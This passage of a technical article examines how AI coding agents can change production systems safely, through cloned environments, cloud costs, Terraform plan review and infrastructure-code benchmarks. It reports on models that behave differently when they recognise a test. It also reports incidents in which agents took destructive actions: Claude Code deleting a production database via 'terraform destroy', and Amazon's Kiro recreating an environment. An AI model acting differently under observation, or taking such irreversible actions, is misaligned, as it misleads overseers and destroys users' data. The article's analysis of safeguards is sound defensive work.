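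Anthropic's audit of a sister model, Claude Mythos 5.2, suggests that awareness of being tested can affect its behaviour too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the audit found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or by how much. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found that several Chinese models changed their behaviour when they recognised a safety test.

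Models also mistake real systems for simulations, as Anthropic's models did with the internet. Anthropic considers it an open research problem to build tests that are representative of how a model behaves in real use.

The value of a successful test depends on whether the shop moves a script or the agent itself from the clone to production. A reviewer can read a script and an ordinary program can run it, so it makes little difference whether the agent thought it was in a test. The reviewer should still check that the script doesn't behave differently depending on where it is running. A month of good behaviour on clones is weak evidence for giving the agent itself write access to production. The agent may behave better or worse there, and the team can't tell from the published results which to expect from a new model. Starting the agent in shadow mode in production would be safer.

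### From a test result to a claim about production

Singh and colleagues, at Fujitsu Research of Europe, set out what a team has to establish before a test result supports a claim about real use. The team first states the claim and then checks six kinds of assumption behind it:

- **Fidelity:** the test environment represents the properties that the claim depends on.
- **Coverage:** the test included the relevant events and attacks.
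- **Observability:** the monitoring could record what mattered.
- **Containment:** the team has limited the harm that the test itself could do.
- **Transfer:** there is a reason to expect the same result in the real setting.
- **Governance:** someone with the authority to do so reviews the records and uses them in the decision.

They then define fifteen properties to grade. Five concern the basic quality of the test: realistic surroundings, control over the scenarios, observability, containment and reproducibility. Seven concern realism and integration: timing, networks, physical equipment, the use of production software or hardware, comparisons of test results with real ones, deliberate attacks and faults, and whether scenarios work in other tools. The last three are the capacity to run enough tests, openness to inspection, and records of approvals and remaining risks.

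Each property gets a grade of strong, moderate, weak or absent for the particular claim, and unclear evidence counts as absent. If *D* is the claim and *e*(*d*) the grade of a property *d* that it needs, then the support for the claim, *L*(*D*), can be no better than the lowest of these grades:

*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*)

This is a ranking and not a probability of safety, and even strong grades throughout don't prove the claim.

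In one of the paper's examples, an agent completes most tasks in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test environments with self-hosted websites and simulated tools. This result supports only the claim that the agent completes these tasks with the permissions it has in the sandbox. It does not show that the agent can safely use real accounts, because the tests can be strong on observability and reproducibility but contain no evidence that permission limits would hold there.

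A test on an idle clone can't support the shop's claim that the index build won't delay orders. The clone's data and database software closely match production, but no orders are arriving, so even another 100 runs would provide no evidence about the build's effect under load. A single run with orders arriving would be more informative. Without one, the shop can claim only that the script ran without errors on that night's data.

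Singh and colleagues wrote mainly about robots and industrial systems. They assigned the grades by their own judgement and reported no new experiments. The lowest-grade rule is also strict, because one weak property caps the grade of the whole claim, however good the other evidence is. The rule is most useful for finding which test is still missing.

The table below applies this reasoning to five common kinds of change. It assumes a fresh clone with production's data and settings but no realistic load.

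| Change | What a clean test on the clone establishes | What can still go wrong in production | Support for making the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package upgrade | The new version installs, starts and works with the copied settings and data | Slow memory leaks, faults under load, and outside programs that need the old version | Strong for ordinary functions, weak for long-term or heavy use |
| Schema change | The copied rows satisfy the new rule, and the copied programs work with it | Locks, delayed replicas, new kinds of rows, and programs missing from the clone | Strong for existing data, absent for delays to customers |
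| Network rule | The copied services can still reach one another | Different routes and addresses, and outside companies that accept connections only from production | Moderate within the stack, absent for outside connections |
| Capacity change | The programs start with the new settings | Long waits near full load, and shared limits such as database connections | Weak until the team adds a realistic load |
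| Permission change | The tested programs have the access they need, and the cloud refuses the forbidden actions the team tried | Different policies in the production account, and a monthly job that needs a permission the team removed | Moderate for adding a permission, weak for removing one |

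## What copies cost in money and time

At AWS's mid-2026 prices, a full clone of the shop costs about a dollar an hour to run, which is cheap for an afternoon's test. The bill gets large when agents start many clones and nobody deletes them, and several of the charges are easy to miss.

### The parts of the bill

AWS charges for a container's processors and memory by the second, from when the container starts downloading its image, with a one-minute minimum. It charges for at least ten minutes each time a database server starts, according to AWS's *Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL pricing*.

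Network equipment has an hourly fee even if the clone barely uses it. The shop's clone needs a gateway, which lets machines with private addresses open connections to the internet, and a load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among containers. AWS bills any part of a gateway hour as a full hour, according to its *Amazon VPC* price page, and applies the same rule to load balancers. If an agent makes 12 five-minute clones in an hour, the shop pays for 12 gateway hours, 12 load-balancer hours and two database hours. Google Cloud's hourly gateway fee depends on how many machines use the gateway, up to 32, according to *Cloud NAT pricing*, which suits small clones better.

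Linux and PostgreSQL need no paid licence. A Windows container with one processor and 2 GB of memory costs about $0.16 an hour on AWS, compared with $0.05 for Linux, partly because of a licence fee for each processor. Old software can also cost extra. If production still runs PostgreSQL 12, the clone should too, and AWS charges an extra $0.10 per processor-hour to support it, rising to $0.20 in March 2027.

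The agent's model usage adds to the cost of running the copy. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. An agent normally sends the whole conversation so far with every request, so if each turn adds *k* tokens, *n* turns send about *kn*²/2 tokens in total. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the cost, though many providers discount text they have recently processed. A clone that fails for reasons unrelated to the task wastes model usage as well as machine time.

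Someone also has to keep the cloning scripts, the masking program and the stand-in services working as production changes. Suppose this takes two eight-hour days a month at $100 an hour. That is $1,600, or $40 per change if the shop makes 40 changes a month.

### A bill for the shop

Suppose the six services, the cache and the queue each run in one container with one processor and 2 GB of memory. The database runs on Aurora, AWS's managed PostgreSQL-compatible database, on a two-processor server that is probably smaller than production's. Each new clone downloads 4 GB through its gateway, mostly container images.

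These are list prices for the eastern United States from May to July 2026. The database prices come from AWS's *Amazon Aurora pricing*, and the load-balancer price from CostBench's *All AWS Elastic Load Balancing (ALB/NLB) Plans & Pricing*. The database price was probably still current in November, when Bytebase's *Memory-optimized (R-family) large instances compared* listed the standard version of the same server at $212 a month, which matches AWS's $0.29 an hour. A month here is 30 days, or 720 hours.

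| Item | Sum for one clone, 4 hours | One clone, 4 hours | One clone, a month | 20 clones, 4 hours | 20 agents sharing one clone, 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | 8 × $0.0494 × 4 | $1.58 | $284.37 | $31.60 | $13.43 |
| Database server | $0.377 × 4 | $1.51 | $271.44 | $30.16 | $31.67 |
| Database storage | 500 GB × $0.225 × 4/720 | $0.63 | $112.50 | $12.50 | $5.63 |
| Load balancer | $0.0305 × 4 | $0.12 | $21.96 | $2.44 | $0.12 |
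| Gateway and its public address | $0.05 × 4 | $0.20 | $36.00 | $4.00 | $0.20 |
| Data through the gateway | 4 GB × $0.045 | $0.18 | $0.18 | $3.60 | $1.53 |
| **Total** | | **$4.21** | **$726.45** | **$84.30** | **$52.57** |

Some columns add up to a cent more or less than their totals because of rounding. The calculation for a month uses 720 hours instead of four, but the clone still downloads its images only once. For 20 clones, every amount is 20 times as large.

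In the last column, the agents share one full clone that routes requests by label. Each agent gets its own checkout, workers and queue, plus a database branch that stores 200 GB of changes. The sums are:

- containers: (8 + 20 × 3) × $0.0494 × 4 = $13.43
- database servers: (1 + 20) × $0.377 × 4 = $31.67
- storage: (500 + 20 × 200) GB × $0.225 × 4/720 = $5.63
- data: (4 + 20 × 1.5) GB × $0.045 = $1.53

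Sharing one clone among 20 agents costs 38% less than giving each agent a full clone. For a single agent, sharing is more expensive, because the shared clone and the agent's own additions cost $6.63 together, while a full clone costs $4.21. Sharing becomes cheaper once there are three agents.

The branches contribute little to the saving. Storing 300 GB less for four hours saves 38 cents per agent, and every branch still needs a database server. Branches are more valuable for the time they save.

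The table uses Aurora's I/O-Optimized option, which includes disk operations in the price. Under the standard option, the server and storage would cost about 70 cents less for four hours, but AWS would charge $0.20 per million disk operations. PostgreSQL reads the 200 GB orders table in 8 KB pages to fill in the warehouses, which takes 25 million reads and costs $5. If it writes 300 GB of log, which AWS counts in 4 KB units, the 75 million writes cost another $15. The index build reads the table again for $5. One run of the agent's script would therefore cost about $25, six times as much as the entire clone in the table, and 20 agents running it once each would add $500.

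### Why agents change the sum

An engineer usually works in one test environment at a time and remembers that it exists. An agent can start a new clone after every failed attempt, and 20 agents can do this at once. If an agent's session crashes or reaches its usage limit, nothing in the conversation will prompt it to delete its clones.

Suppose the shop's agents make 100 clones a week and use each for four hours. The planned cost is $421 a week. If the agents fail to delete two in every 100, 24 leftover clones are running after 12 weeks. Each costs $169 a week, for a total of about $4,070 a week, nearly ten times the planned amount. The team could easily miss this at first, because two leftover clones add only $339 to the first week's bill.

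### Sandman

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes a service that Amazon built to train coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. Each attempt needs a sandbox, here a container with the project's code and tools, and tests normally grade the result in a second sandbox. In two weeks of October, the service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs. In a later scale-up, 11,858 sandboxes ran at once.

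Demand for new sandboxes came in bursts, with one group of runs averaging 1.8 a second but reaching 132 in a single second when two runs started together. In a test with 10,000 simultaneous requests, where the servers already had the images, half the sandboxes were usable after 116 seconds and all of them after 308. In separate measurements, a sandbox typically started in 4.1 seconds if the server had the image and 17.4 seconds if it had to download it.

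Sandboxes in the sampled runs spent 74–91% of their running time idle while the model generated its next action. In another sample, 198 sandboxes used an average of 10.5% of the processor capacity and 1.9% of the memory reserved for them.

A warm pool starts sandboxes before they are needed. In three pairs of training runs, the pool cut the typical wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but the runs with the pool reserved 2.46 times as many processor-hours. After the first step, training steps were 8.7 seconds shorter on average with the pool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21 seconds longer, so the experiment doesn't establish that the pool made training faster. Sandman now leaves it off by default. In a different experiment, the pool could hold only 32 sandboxes and refilled slowly, so half the gradings had to wait for a new sandbox, typically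 for 38.6 seconds.

Yan and colleagues also document 41 operating problems, many involving services that all the sandboxes shared. In one group of runs, about 9% of attempts to start an agent session failed, nearly always because a program that checks every new container was unreachable. In a stress test, callers stopped waiting for requests that the cluster had already accepted. The cluster created the sandboxes anyway, and 5,904 remained until the end of the job, at least 4,181 more than the agents could use. Sandman now tracks a request after its caller stops waiting, and either deletes the late sandbox or adds it to the pool.

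For three of the four groups of runs, the sandboxes cost an estimated 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs, the chips that trained and ran the model. Across all four groups, the recorded sandbox problems wasted at most 473 of 21,407 GPU-hours, or 2.2%. The wasted GPU time may therefore have cost about as much as the sandboxes did.

These start-up times don't apply to the shop, because a Sandman sandbox is a single container without a 500 GB database. The share of the GPU bill doesn't apply either, because the shop pays for its model by the token. The shop probably will have similar idle time, because any agent has to wait for its model. It will probably also have leftover sandboxes, because a cloud provider can accept a request for a database and create it ten minutes later, even if the agent that requested it has stopped.

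### Lowering the bill

**Expiry times** are the best protection against forgotten clones. The system that creates a clone should give it an owner and a deletion time, and a program outside the agent's control should enforce the deletion time. That program also needs to search the account regularly for machines without an owner, which Sandman doesn't yet do. Expiry can interrupt a long index build, so the agent should be able to request more time and should save its script outside the clone.

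Shutting down idle clones saves less than it seems. If the team stops the shop's containers and database server but deletes nothing, the storage, gateway, public address and load balancer still cost $165 a month, 23% of the full price. AWS also restarts a stopped database automatically after seven days. A clone can look idle while its agent is waiting for the model, so too short a timeout will stop it mid-task.

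Aurora also has a serverless option, which adjusts the database's capacity and can pause it. Matching the 16 GB of memory in the example takes eight capacity units, which cost $1.25 an hour in total ($0.156 each), compared with $0.377 an hour for the ordinary server, so serverless is cheaper only if the database is active less than 30% of the time. The database pauses only when no program is connected to it, so the team would also have to stop the checkout and the workers.

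Two full clones in a warm pool would cost the shop $1,453 a month. They would save each agent a few minutes, but their data would get older while the clones sat idle. The shop could instead keep only the containers ready and create a fresh database branch when an agent needs one.

**Spending limits** work best as limits on the number of clones, because billing figures arrive hours late. With a limit of 20 clones of the size in the table, running them costs the shop at most about $20 an hour, or $484 a day. At that rate, it would take nearly seven months to reach the $100,000 bill that jaimex2 joked about in the aspectrr thread. The limit also has to cover machine size, or an agent with permission to create servers could start one very expensive server. When all 20 clones are in use, the next agent has to wait.

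A server's price is roughly proportional to its size. Bytebase's *db.m7g.large pricing (Amazon RDS)* lists a PostgreSQL server with two processors at $123 a month, and its *db.m7g.4xlarge pricing (Amazon RDS)* lists one with 16 at $984. But load tests on a small server give misleading results, and some programs won't run properly on it. Yan and colleagues found 22 programming tasks whose correct solutions ran out of memory with 8 GB but passed their tests with 16 GB.

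AWS also sells spare container capacity at up to 70% off, but may take it back. For the shop's four-hour clone, this saves at most $1.11. If AWS stops a worker during a test, the agent may blame its own change for the failure, so the saving is hardly worth it here.

### When a clone pays for itself

Let *c* be the cost of cloning per change, *p*₀ the probability that a change causes a failure in production without a clone, *p*₁ the probability with one, and *L* the average loss per failure. Without a clone, the expected loss is *p*₀*L*. With one, the shop pays *c* and still expects to lose *p*₁*L*. Cloning pays when *c* + *p*₁*L* < *p*₀*L*, or:

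*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

The shop can estimate the reduction in probability from its own history. Suppose six of its last 200 changes caused failures, and engineers judge that a test on a clone would have caught four of them. The reduction is 4/200, or 2%. If each change uses two four-hour clones, one for the agent and a fresh one for the reviewer, the clones cost $8.43. Adding $40 for the staff who maintain the system brings *c* to $48.43, before any extra model usage or delay. Cloning saves money if the average failure costs more than $48.43/0.02, or about $2,420.

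*L* should also come from the shop's own records. It includes refunds, the profit on lost orders, and staff hours spent on repairs. An average from other companies' outages would be of little use, because losing the checkout during a sale costs far more than losing the order history page at night.

The reduction depends on the kind of failure as well as the clone. For the blocking index build, an idle clone leaves *p*₀ − *p*₁ close to zero, so it would be worthless even if it were free. Adding test orders costs almost nothing and may raise the reduction considerably. Using 20 clones for the same change costs $84.30, and the extra 19 are worth paying for only if they reveal failures that the first would not or help the agent find a better solution.

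The formula compares averages, so a small shop that could go bankrupt after one long outage has good reason to pay more than the break-even amount.

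## Changing production through infrastructure as code

A team can also protect production without a clone. In the aspectrr thread, turtlebits proposed that the agent should learn how production fits together from the infrastructure code and make its change in that code. After the agent edits the Terraform files, Terraform lists the changes it would make to production and makes them only if somebody approves. The shop pays for no extra machines and copies no customer data. But unless the team adds a test, the change runs for the first time in the live shop.

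### How an edit reaches production

*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three descriptions of the same infrastructure. The code describes what the engineers want. The state is a file in which Terraform records every resource it manages, such as a server or a network rule, with its settings and the cloud's identifier for it. The third description is spread across the cloud, which keeps no central list of resources, so a program has to query each one separately and must already know that it exists.

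Terraform needs the state to match resources in the code to resources in the cloud. The shop's code contains a database called "orders", while AWS gives that database its own identifier. If the state file disappears, Terraform has no record that the database already exists, and it plans to create another.

With an agent, a change goes through five steps:

1. The agent reads the Terraform files and, through a read-only login, the running system. It can look up how many workers are running, for example, or how many connections the database had during the last sale.
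2. It edits the files and submits the edit for review.
3. A separate program runs `terraform plan`. Terraform asks the cloud for the current settings of each resource in the state, compares them with the code and prints a plan. As *Terraform* (2022) explains, the plan contains everything the tool would create, update or destroy to make the infrastructure match the code.
4. An automatic policy check rejects any plan that breaks a fixed rule, such as "never delete a database". A person reads the plans that pass, and approves or refuses them.
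5. The separate program runs `terraform apply`, which carries out the plan and records the results in the state.

Only the program in step 5 needs permission to change production, so the agent can do its work without that permission. The planning program in step 3 should have a read-only login, because Terraform can run an outside program while it plans, and an agent that edits the files can choose which one. The agent should see the printed plan but not the state file, which can contain the database password in plain text.

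The program should save the plan in step 3 and apply that saved plan in step 5. Otherwise Terraform makes a new plan when it applies, which may include changes the reviewer never saw. Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state has changed since the plan was made. If 20 agents submit plans against the same state and the team applies one, the team has to remake the other 19. But if an engineer changes something by hand in the cloud's web console, the state file stays the same, so Terraform will still apply the outdated plan.

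### Reading the shop's plan

Suppose the agent wants eight workers instead of four, so that they finish filling in the old orders sooner. While it is editing the files, it also turns on encryption for the database, because a security scanner recommends it. A shortened version of the plan looks like this:

```
  # aws_ecs_service.workers will be updated in-place
  ~   desired_count     = 4 -> 8

  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
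  -/+ storage_encrypted = false -> true   # forces replacement

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

A tilde marks a resource that Terraform would change in place. A plus sign alone marks one it would create, and a minus sign alone marks one it would delete. The combination "-/+" means that Terraform would delete the resource and create a new one.

The reviewer should read the last line of the plan first. Adding workers shouldn't destroy anything, so "1 to destroy" is reason enough to stop. AWS can't encrypt an existing database in place, so Terraform would delete the database that holds the orders and create an empty one. A reviewer who read only the edited code would see one new line that looks like an improvement.

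Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting makes planning fail if the plan would delete a protected resource. The setting is in the same files that the agent edits, so the agent can remove it. AWS has its own deletion protection for databases. When it is on, the plan still shows the deletion, but AWS refuses it during the apply. The code can also switch off this protection, but that change would appear in a separate plan. The policy check should be stored somewhere the agent can't edit.

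Increasing the number of workers from four to eight could also exhaust the database's connections. If each worker handles ten jobs at once and each job holds a connection, the workers will use 80 connections instead of 40. If the other services use 30, the total is 110, which is over PostgreSQL's default limit of 100. The change looks harmless in the plan because the plan shows the number of workers but not the number of connections.

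The plan doesn't show the riskiest part of the warehouse task, which is adding the new column and its index, because the shop's Terraform code manages the database server and not the tables inside it. The team separately reviews and runs the script that adds them.

### What the code leaves out

Infrastructure code stops matching production when somebody changes production without changing the code. Yang and colleagues learned from interviews at a large cloud provider why engineers do this. During an incident, engineers need the fastest fix. When they tune performance, they try many settings, and editing the code for each would be tedious. When they look for a fault, they turn on extra logging for an hour and forget to record the change.

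If the shop raised the number of checkout containers from 6 to 12 by hand during its last sale and the code still contains 6, the next plan will include the line "12 -> 6", whatever the plan's purpose. If the reviewer overlooks that line, Terraform will halve the checkout's capacity. A plan shows this kind of drift, but it leaves out any server that somebody created by hand, such as the one that runs the forgotten import of phone orders, because that server isn't in Terraform's state.

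#### Importing what is already running

Commenters in the thread recommended tools such as Terraformer for turning a running system into code, but Yang and colleagues are less confident in these tools, which support only some types of resource. The code they produce is hard to maintain and contains fixed identifiers where an engineer would write a reference. For larger systems, the code often has syntax errors or can't be used.

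Import tools provide only a first draft of the shop's code, because the identifiers in it are fixed. If the code places the checkout in a network by its production identifier, it fails in a new account, where that network doesn't exist. Someone, perhaps the agent, has to replace every fixed identifier before the shop can rebuild anything.

#### Repairing drift with an agent

Yang and colleagues built an agent called NSync that updates existing code to match changes made by hand. Every change to a cloud account, whatever tool makes it, ends in a request that the cloud provider logs. NSync reads the log, ignores changes that somebody later undid, works out what the engineer wanted, and edits the code accordingly.

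In the test, the researchers made 372 changes to the running systems of five Terraform projects without changing the code. The projects had between 47 and 1,930 resources. The test compared NSync with a general-purpose agent, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. A repair counted as correct if Terraform then found no difference between the code and the running system. NSync succeeded at the first attempt in 80% of cases, and the general-purpose agent in 49%. With three attempts, NSync succeeded in 97% and the general-purpose agent in 71%.

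After long plans filled up its context, the general-purpose agent wrongly concluded that applying the old code would fix the drift. This mistake would be dangerous in the shop because applying the old code would undo the engineer's change. A repair agent should therefore be able to propose edits to the code but not apply them.

An agent with read-only access can also be misled by a broken tool. Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026), in *RIVA*, made some monitoring tools return empty results without an error. They used gpt-oss:120b, an open model from OpenAI, to find faults in a test system. When the tool for reading logs was broken, an ordinary agent's success at locating faults fell from 22.2% to 11.1%. RIVA makes the agent check each fact in at least two different ways before it draws a conclusion. This raised average success from 28.0% to 43.8% with working tools and from 27.3% to 50.0%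 with a broken one. RIVA did better with a broken tool than with working ones, so chance or a difference in the tasks probably affected these averages. The precaution still makes sense for the shop, because an agent whose login lacks permission to list servers in a second region may get an empty list even when servers are running there.

#### How much read-only access reveals

The disagreement in the thread was partly about whether an agent can learn enough without a clone. dengsauve uses an agent from Pulumi, a company whose tool resembles Terraform, and found it very good at troubleshooting because it has information about the cloud's current state and recent changes. dengsauve found Microsoft's Copilot for Azure useless in comparison. This is one user's experience, but it fits aspectrr's view that agents need information about the running system, and it suggests that they can get a lot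 of that information by reading.

Without a clone, the agent in the shop could find the nightly import in the connection log and see from the load figures how close the database comes to its connection limit. But it couldn't learn from reading alone how the import script reacts when PostgreSQL rejects an order. The script might stop, retry forever, or skip the order without reporting it. To find out, somebody has to run the script against a database with the new rule.

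### How often model-written code works

turtlebits also wrote that models are already very good at infrastructure code. The first large benchmark suggested otherwise. Kon, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *IaC-Eval*, gave models 458 written requests for AWS infrastructure and checked whether the resulting Terraform code matched a specification of each request. The best model, GPT-4, succeeded at the first attempt in 19.36% of cases, while it solved 86.6% of the problems in a popular Python benchmark.

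Later benchmarks define success quite differently. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) updates 186 of the IaC-Eval tasks and requires valid code from which Terraform can produce a plan, then uses a program to check the result against the request. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) has models edit existing projects, as the shop's agent would, and runs tests on the output. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest and deploys the code in an empty AWS account.

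| Benchmark | Task | What counts as success | Best first attempt | Best after feedback on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IaC-Eval (2024) | Write new Terraform code | The code matches the specification | 19.4% | not reported |
| Updated IaC-Eval (2026) | Write new Terraform code | Terraform can plan it, and it matches the specification | 70.4% | 84.4%, up to 4 attempts |
| SWE-InfraBench (2026) | Edit existing code for AWS's CDK tool | The output passes all tests | 34% | 65%, 2 attempts |
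| DPIaC-Eval (2025) | Write new code for AWS's CloudFormation tool | AWS creates everything | 30.2% | 95.5%, up to 15 attempts |

These figures understate what the models of late 2026 can do. SWE-InfraBench appeared in June 2026 but tested models from early 2025. GPT-4o, an older model, scored the 70.4% and 84.4% with access to Terraform's documentation. With neither documentation nor feedback, the newer GPT-5.4 reached 62.4% at its first attempt, compared with 41.4% for GPT-4o. Jouini didn't test GPT-5.4 with both documentation and feedback, but it would probably have done better than GPT-4o.

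Feedback helps in every benchmark that offers it, and agents can get feedback by running the planning command and reading the errors. However, some of the improvement may be artificial. Tarasova and colleagues warn that their error messages often contained the exact value the test expected, so a model could copy it without understanding the problem.

Jouini also tested showing the model the rules that the program will check. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 84.4% to 93.0%, and failures at this last check fell from 14 to 3. Most of these failures had come from missing information. The result modestly supports aspectrr's argument, though here a written document supplied the information and no clone was needed.

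#### Deployed, but not what was asked for

Code that deploys can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had an expert list the resources and settings that 51 of their tasks required. On average, the models' final versions included all the required resources in 58.8% of cases, and all the resources and settings in only 25.2%. A missing setting isn't always a serious error, since the written request may have left it open. But a reviewer who sees a successful deployment knows little about whether the model did what the engineer wanted. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) found the same problem in Terraform code. Its best method succeeded in 62.6% of cases, and it recommends that teams plan for a normal failure rate of about 40%.

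Valid code can still fail security checks. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) ran two security scanners on the valid code from seven models. Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper calls Claude Opus 4, did best. With detailed security instructions, 92.5% of its files passed Trivy, but only 23.1% passed Checkov. The scanners check different rules, and a file counted as failing Checkov if it broke even one rule, however minor. A team that uses one scanner as its policy check should know which rules that scanner covers.

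The same study shows how much a first attempt can understate what a model can do. GPT-5.4 wrote valid code in 85.3% of its attempts, but Terraform could produce a plan for only 73.1% of that valid code. Across all the models, 346 of the 413 failed plans failed because the code declared a variable and never gave it a value, which an agent that sees the error can fix in a minute.

So turtlebits was largely right about writing code from a clear request, if the agent can read documentation and correct its errors. The evidence is weaker for changes to a large existing system, and none of these benchmarks measures whether an update interrupts service to customers.

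### Errors that appear only after approval

Terraform makes its plan from the code, the state and the current settings of known resources, without checking whether the cloud would accept the change. *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2024) presents Zodiac, a tool that looks for the rules Terraform doesn't enforce. For example, Microsoft Azure requires a virtual machine and its network card to be in the same region, but Terraform accepts code that puts them in different ones.

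Zodiac finds possible rules of this kind in public Terraform projects. It tests a rule by deploying two nearly identical versions of some code, one that obeys the rule and one that breaks it. It accepts the rule if only the version that breaks it fails to deploy. Zodiac found more than 500 rules this way, and the researchers later rejected about 5% of them.

The versions that broke a rule failed at these points:

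- 5.84% failed when Terraform compared the code with the existing resources.
- 74.94% failed when Terraform asked Azure to create something.
- 7.79% failed later, while Terraform waited for a slow resource to become ready.
- 2.43% failed silently. The apply seemed to succeed, but a resource created later had usually overwritten an earlier one.

About 85% of the failures therefore came after a reviewer would have approved the plan. The researchers broke the rules on purpose, so this figure doesn't measure how often ordinary changes fail.

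The researchers also searched all the public projects they had used to test the rules and found real violations in 85 of them (2.0%). Even experts make these mistakes, since four of the official examples for using Terraform with Azure contained a violation.

A failed apply can leave production half changed. Suppose the shop tries to connect its cloud network to the new warehouse's network through a private tunnel, but both networks use the same address range. Terraform creates the new network and its servers, and then the cloud provider rejects the tunnel. Azure mostly doesn't allow a network's address range to change after the network is created, so the team would have to delete the new network and everything in it and start again. Qiu and colleagues estimate that breaking one of their rules can, in the worst case, force a team to recreate about seven types of resource and delay about six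 more. Zhang and colleagues note that Terraform has no built-in way to roll back a failed deployment, whereas CloudFormation manages all of a deployment's resources as one unit.

Later benchmarks confirm that checking the code isn't enough. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 42.7% of the files with correct syntax failed when AWS tried to deploy them. The tool itself may also contain faults. According to a talk at SPLASH (2026), a programming conference, researchers have mostly tested infrastructure code and paid little attention to the engines that run it.

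### How an agent destroyed a course platform with Terraform

The worst documented failure of this approach had little to do with badly written code. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. Writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes how Claude Code deleted the club's course platform on 26 February 2026, including 2.5 years of homework, projects and rankings:

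1. Grigorev wanted to move another website to AWS. He added it to the platform's Terraform code to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two separate.
2. He had changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the platform and planned to build everything again.
3. He let Claude run the plan and the apply without reading the plan first. When he noticed the long list of new resources, he stopped the apply, but Terraform had already created some of them.
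4. He asked Claude to find and delete the duplicates with AWS's own commands. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder, with its state file, to the new computer.
5. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice.
6. Claude then proposed `terraform destroy`, the command that deletes everything in the state, as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it run.

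The command would have deleted only the duplicates if it had used the state from step 3. It used the old state instead, so it deleted the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers. The database's automatic snapshots disappeared too. AWS's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev had moved to a more expensive support plan to get a quick answer, and the plan adds about 10% to his bill.

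Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a small set-up mistake made on a new laptop. The missing state file explains the duplicates, but it would not have deleted anything by itself. For that to happen, the old state also had to be restored and a destroy command had to run without anyone checking it. Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for a "yes", but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, the introduction to an interview with him, notes that he knows Terraform well enough to teach it.

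In *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, a discussion started by dsr12 (2026), grizmaldi wrote that the whole point of having two steps is to check the plan before applying it, whoever runs the commands. Grigorev accepts the blame and no longer lets Claude execute Terraform commands. He reads every plan and runs it himself. The Terraform state is now in shared storage, so he won't lose it by switching laptops. He switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and he keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query on it.

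The shop's five steps would have stopped this at two points. The agent would have had no login that could delete anything, and a policy check would have rejected a plan to destroy a database. A clone wouldn't have helped if the agent had kept its access to production, as PocketOS's agent did.

### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported a similar case at Amazon. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make a change in December 2025, and the agent chose to delete and recreate an environment. A service that customers use to examine their AWS costs was interrupted for 13 hours.

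Amazon disputed the newspaper's account of the cause. It called the interruption a user error, because an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also stressed that the interruption affected one service in one region. Amazon has since begun requiring peer review for production access.

The two versions are compatible, because an agent can pick a destructive action and loose permissions can let it through. The shop can use Amazon's remedy, a second person's approval, which is step 4 above.

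### Combining code with a copy

JimDabell and raw_anon_1111 combine the two approaches by letting Claude work in a separate cloud account built from code. Deploying to such an account exposes most of the errors that a plan can't, because the cloud has to create each resource. Qiu and colleagues' test deployments cost less than a dollar each, although they were small. Deploying there still won't expose limits specific to the production account or region.

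The team should first build the current version of the shop in the test account and then apply the agent's change to it. If the team builds the account directly from the agent's new code, AWS creates an encrypted database without an error, and nobody learns that the same code would delete the existing one. Adding a few rows of invented data to the database before the change would make the loss obvious.

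The second combination is aspectrr's, in which the agent explores a clone and writes the code afterwards. For the shop, this has a practical difficulty. Terraform's state doesn't include servers that came from copied disks, so Terraform can't update them, and the agent can't test its Terraform code there. It is easier to let Terraform build the clone's servers and network in the separate account, with their own state file, and to start the database from a branch of production's data. The warehouse task would then go like this:

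1. Terraform builds the current version of the shop in the clones' account, and the database starts from a masked branch.
2. The agent experiments freely, with test orders arriving, until the column, the index and the workers' settings all work.
3. It puts the settings into the Terraform files and the database changes into a script.
4. The team applies both to a second, fresh clone to check that they are complete.
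5. Terraform makes a plan for production, and the reviewer compares it with the plan for the second clone.
6. The team applies the production plan and runs the script.

The two plans in step 5 should contain the same changes apart from names and addresses. If production's plan also contains the line "12 -> 6" for the checkout, the reviewer has found drift and can correct the code before the apply. This comparison takes little effort and requires both a clone and a plan.

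The table compares the approaches for the warehouse task. The costs use the four-hour clone from the shop's bill, without the agent's model usage.

| Approach | What it reveals | What it endangers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
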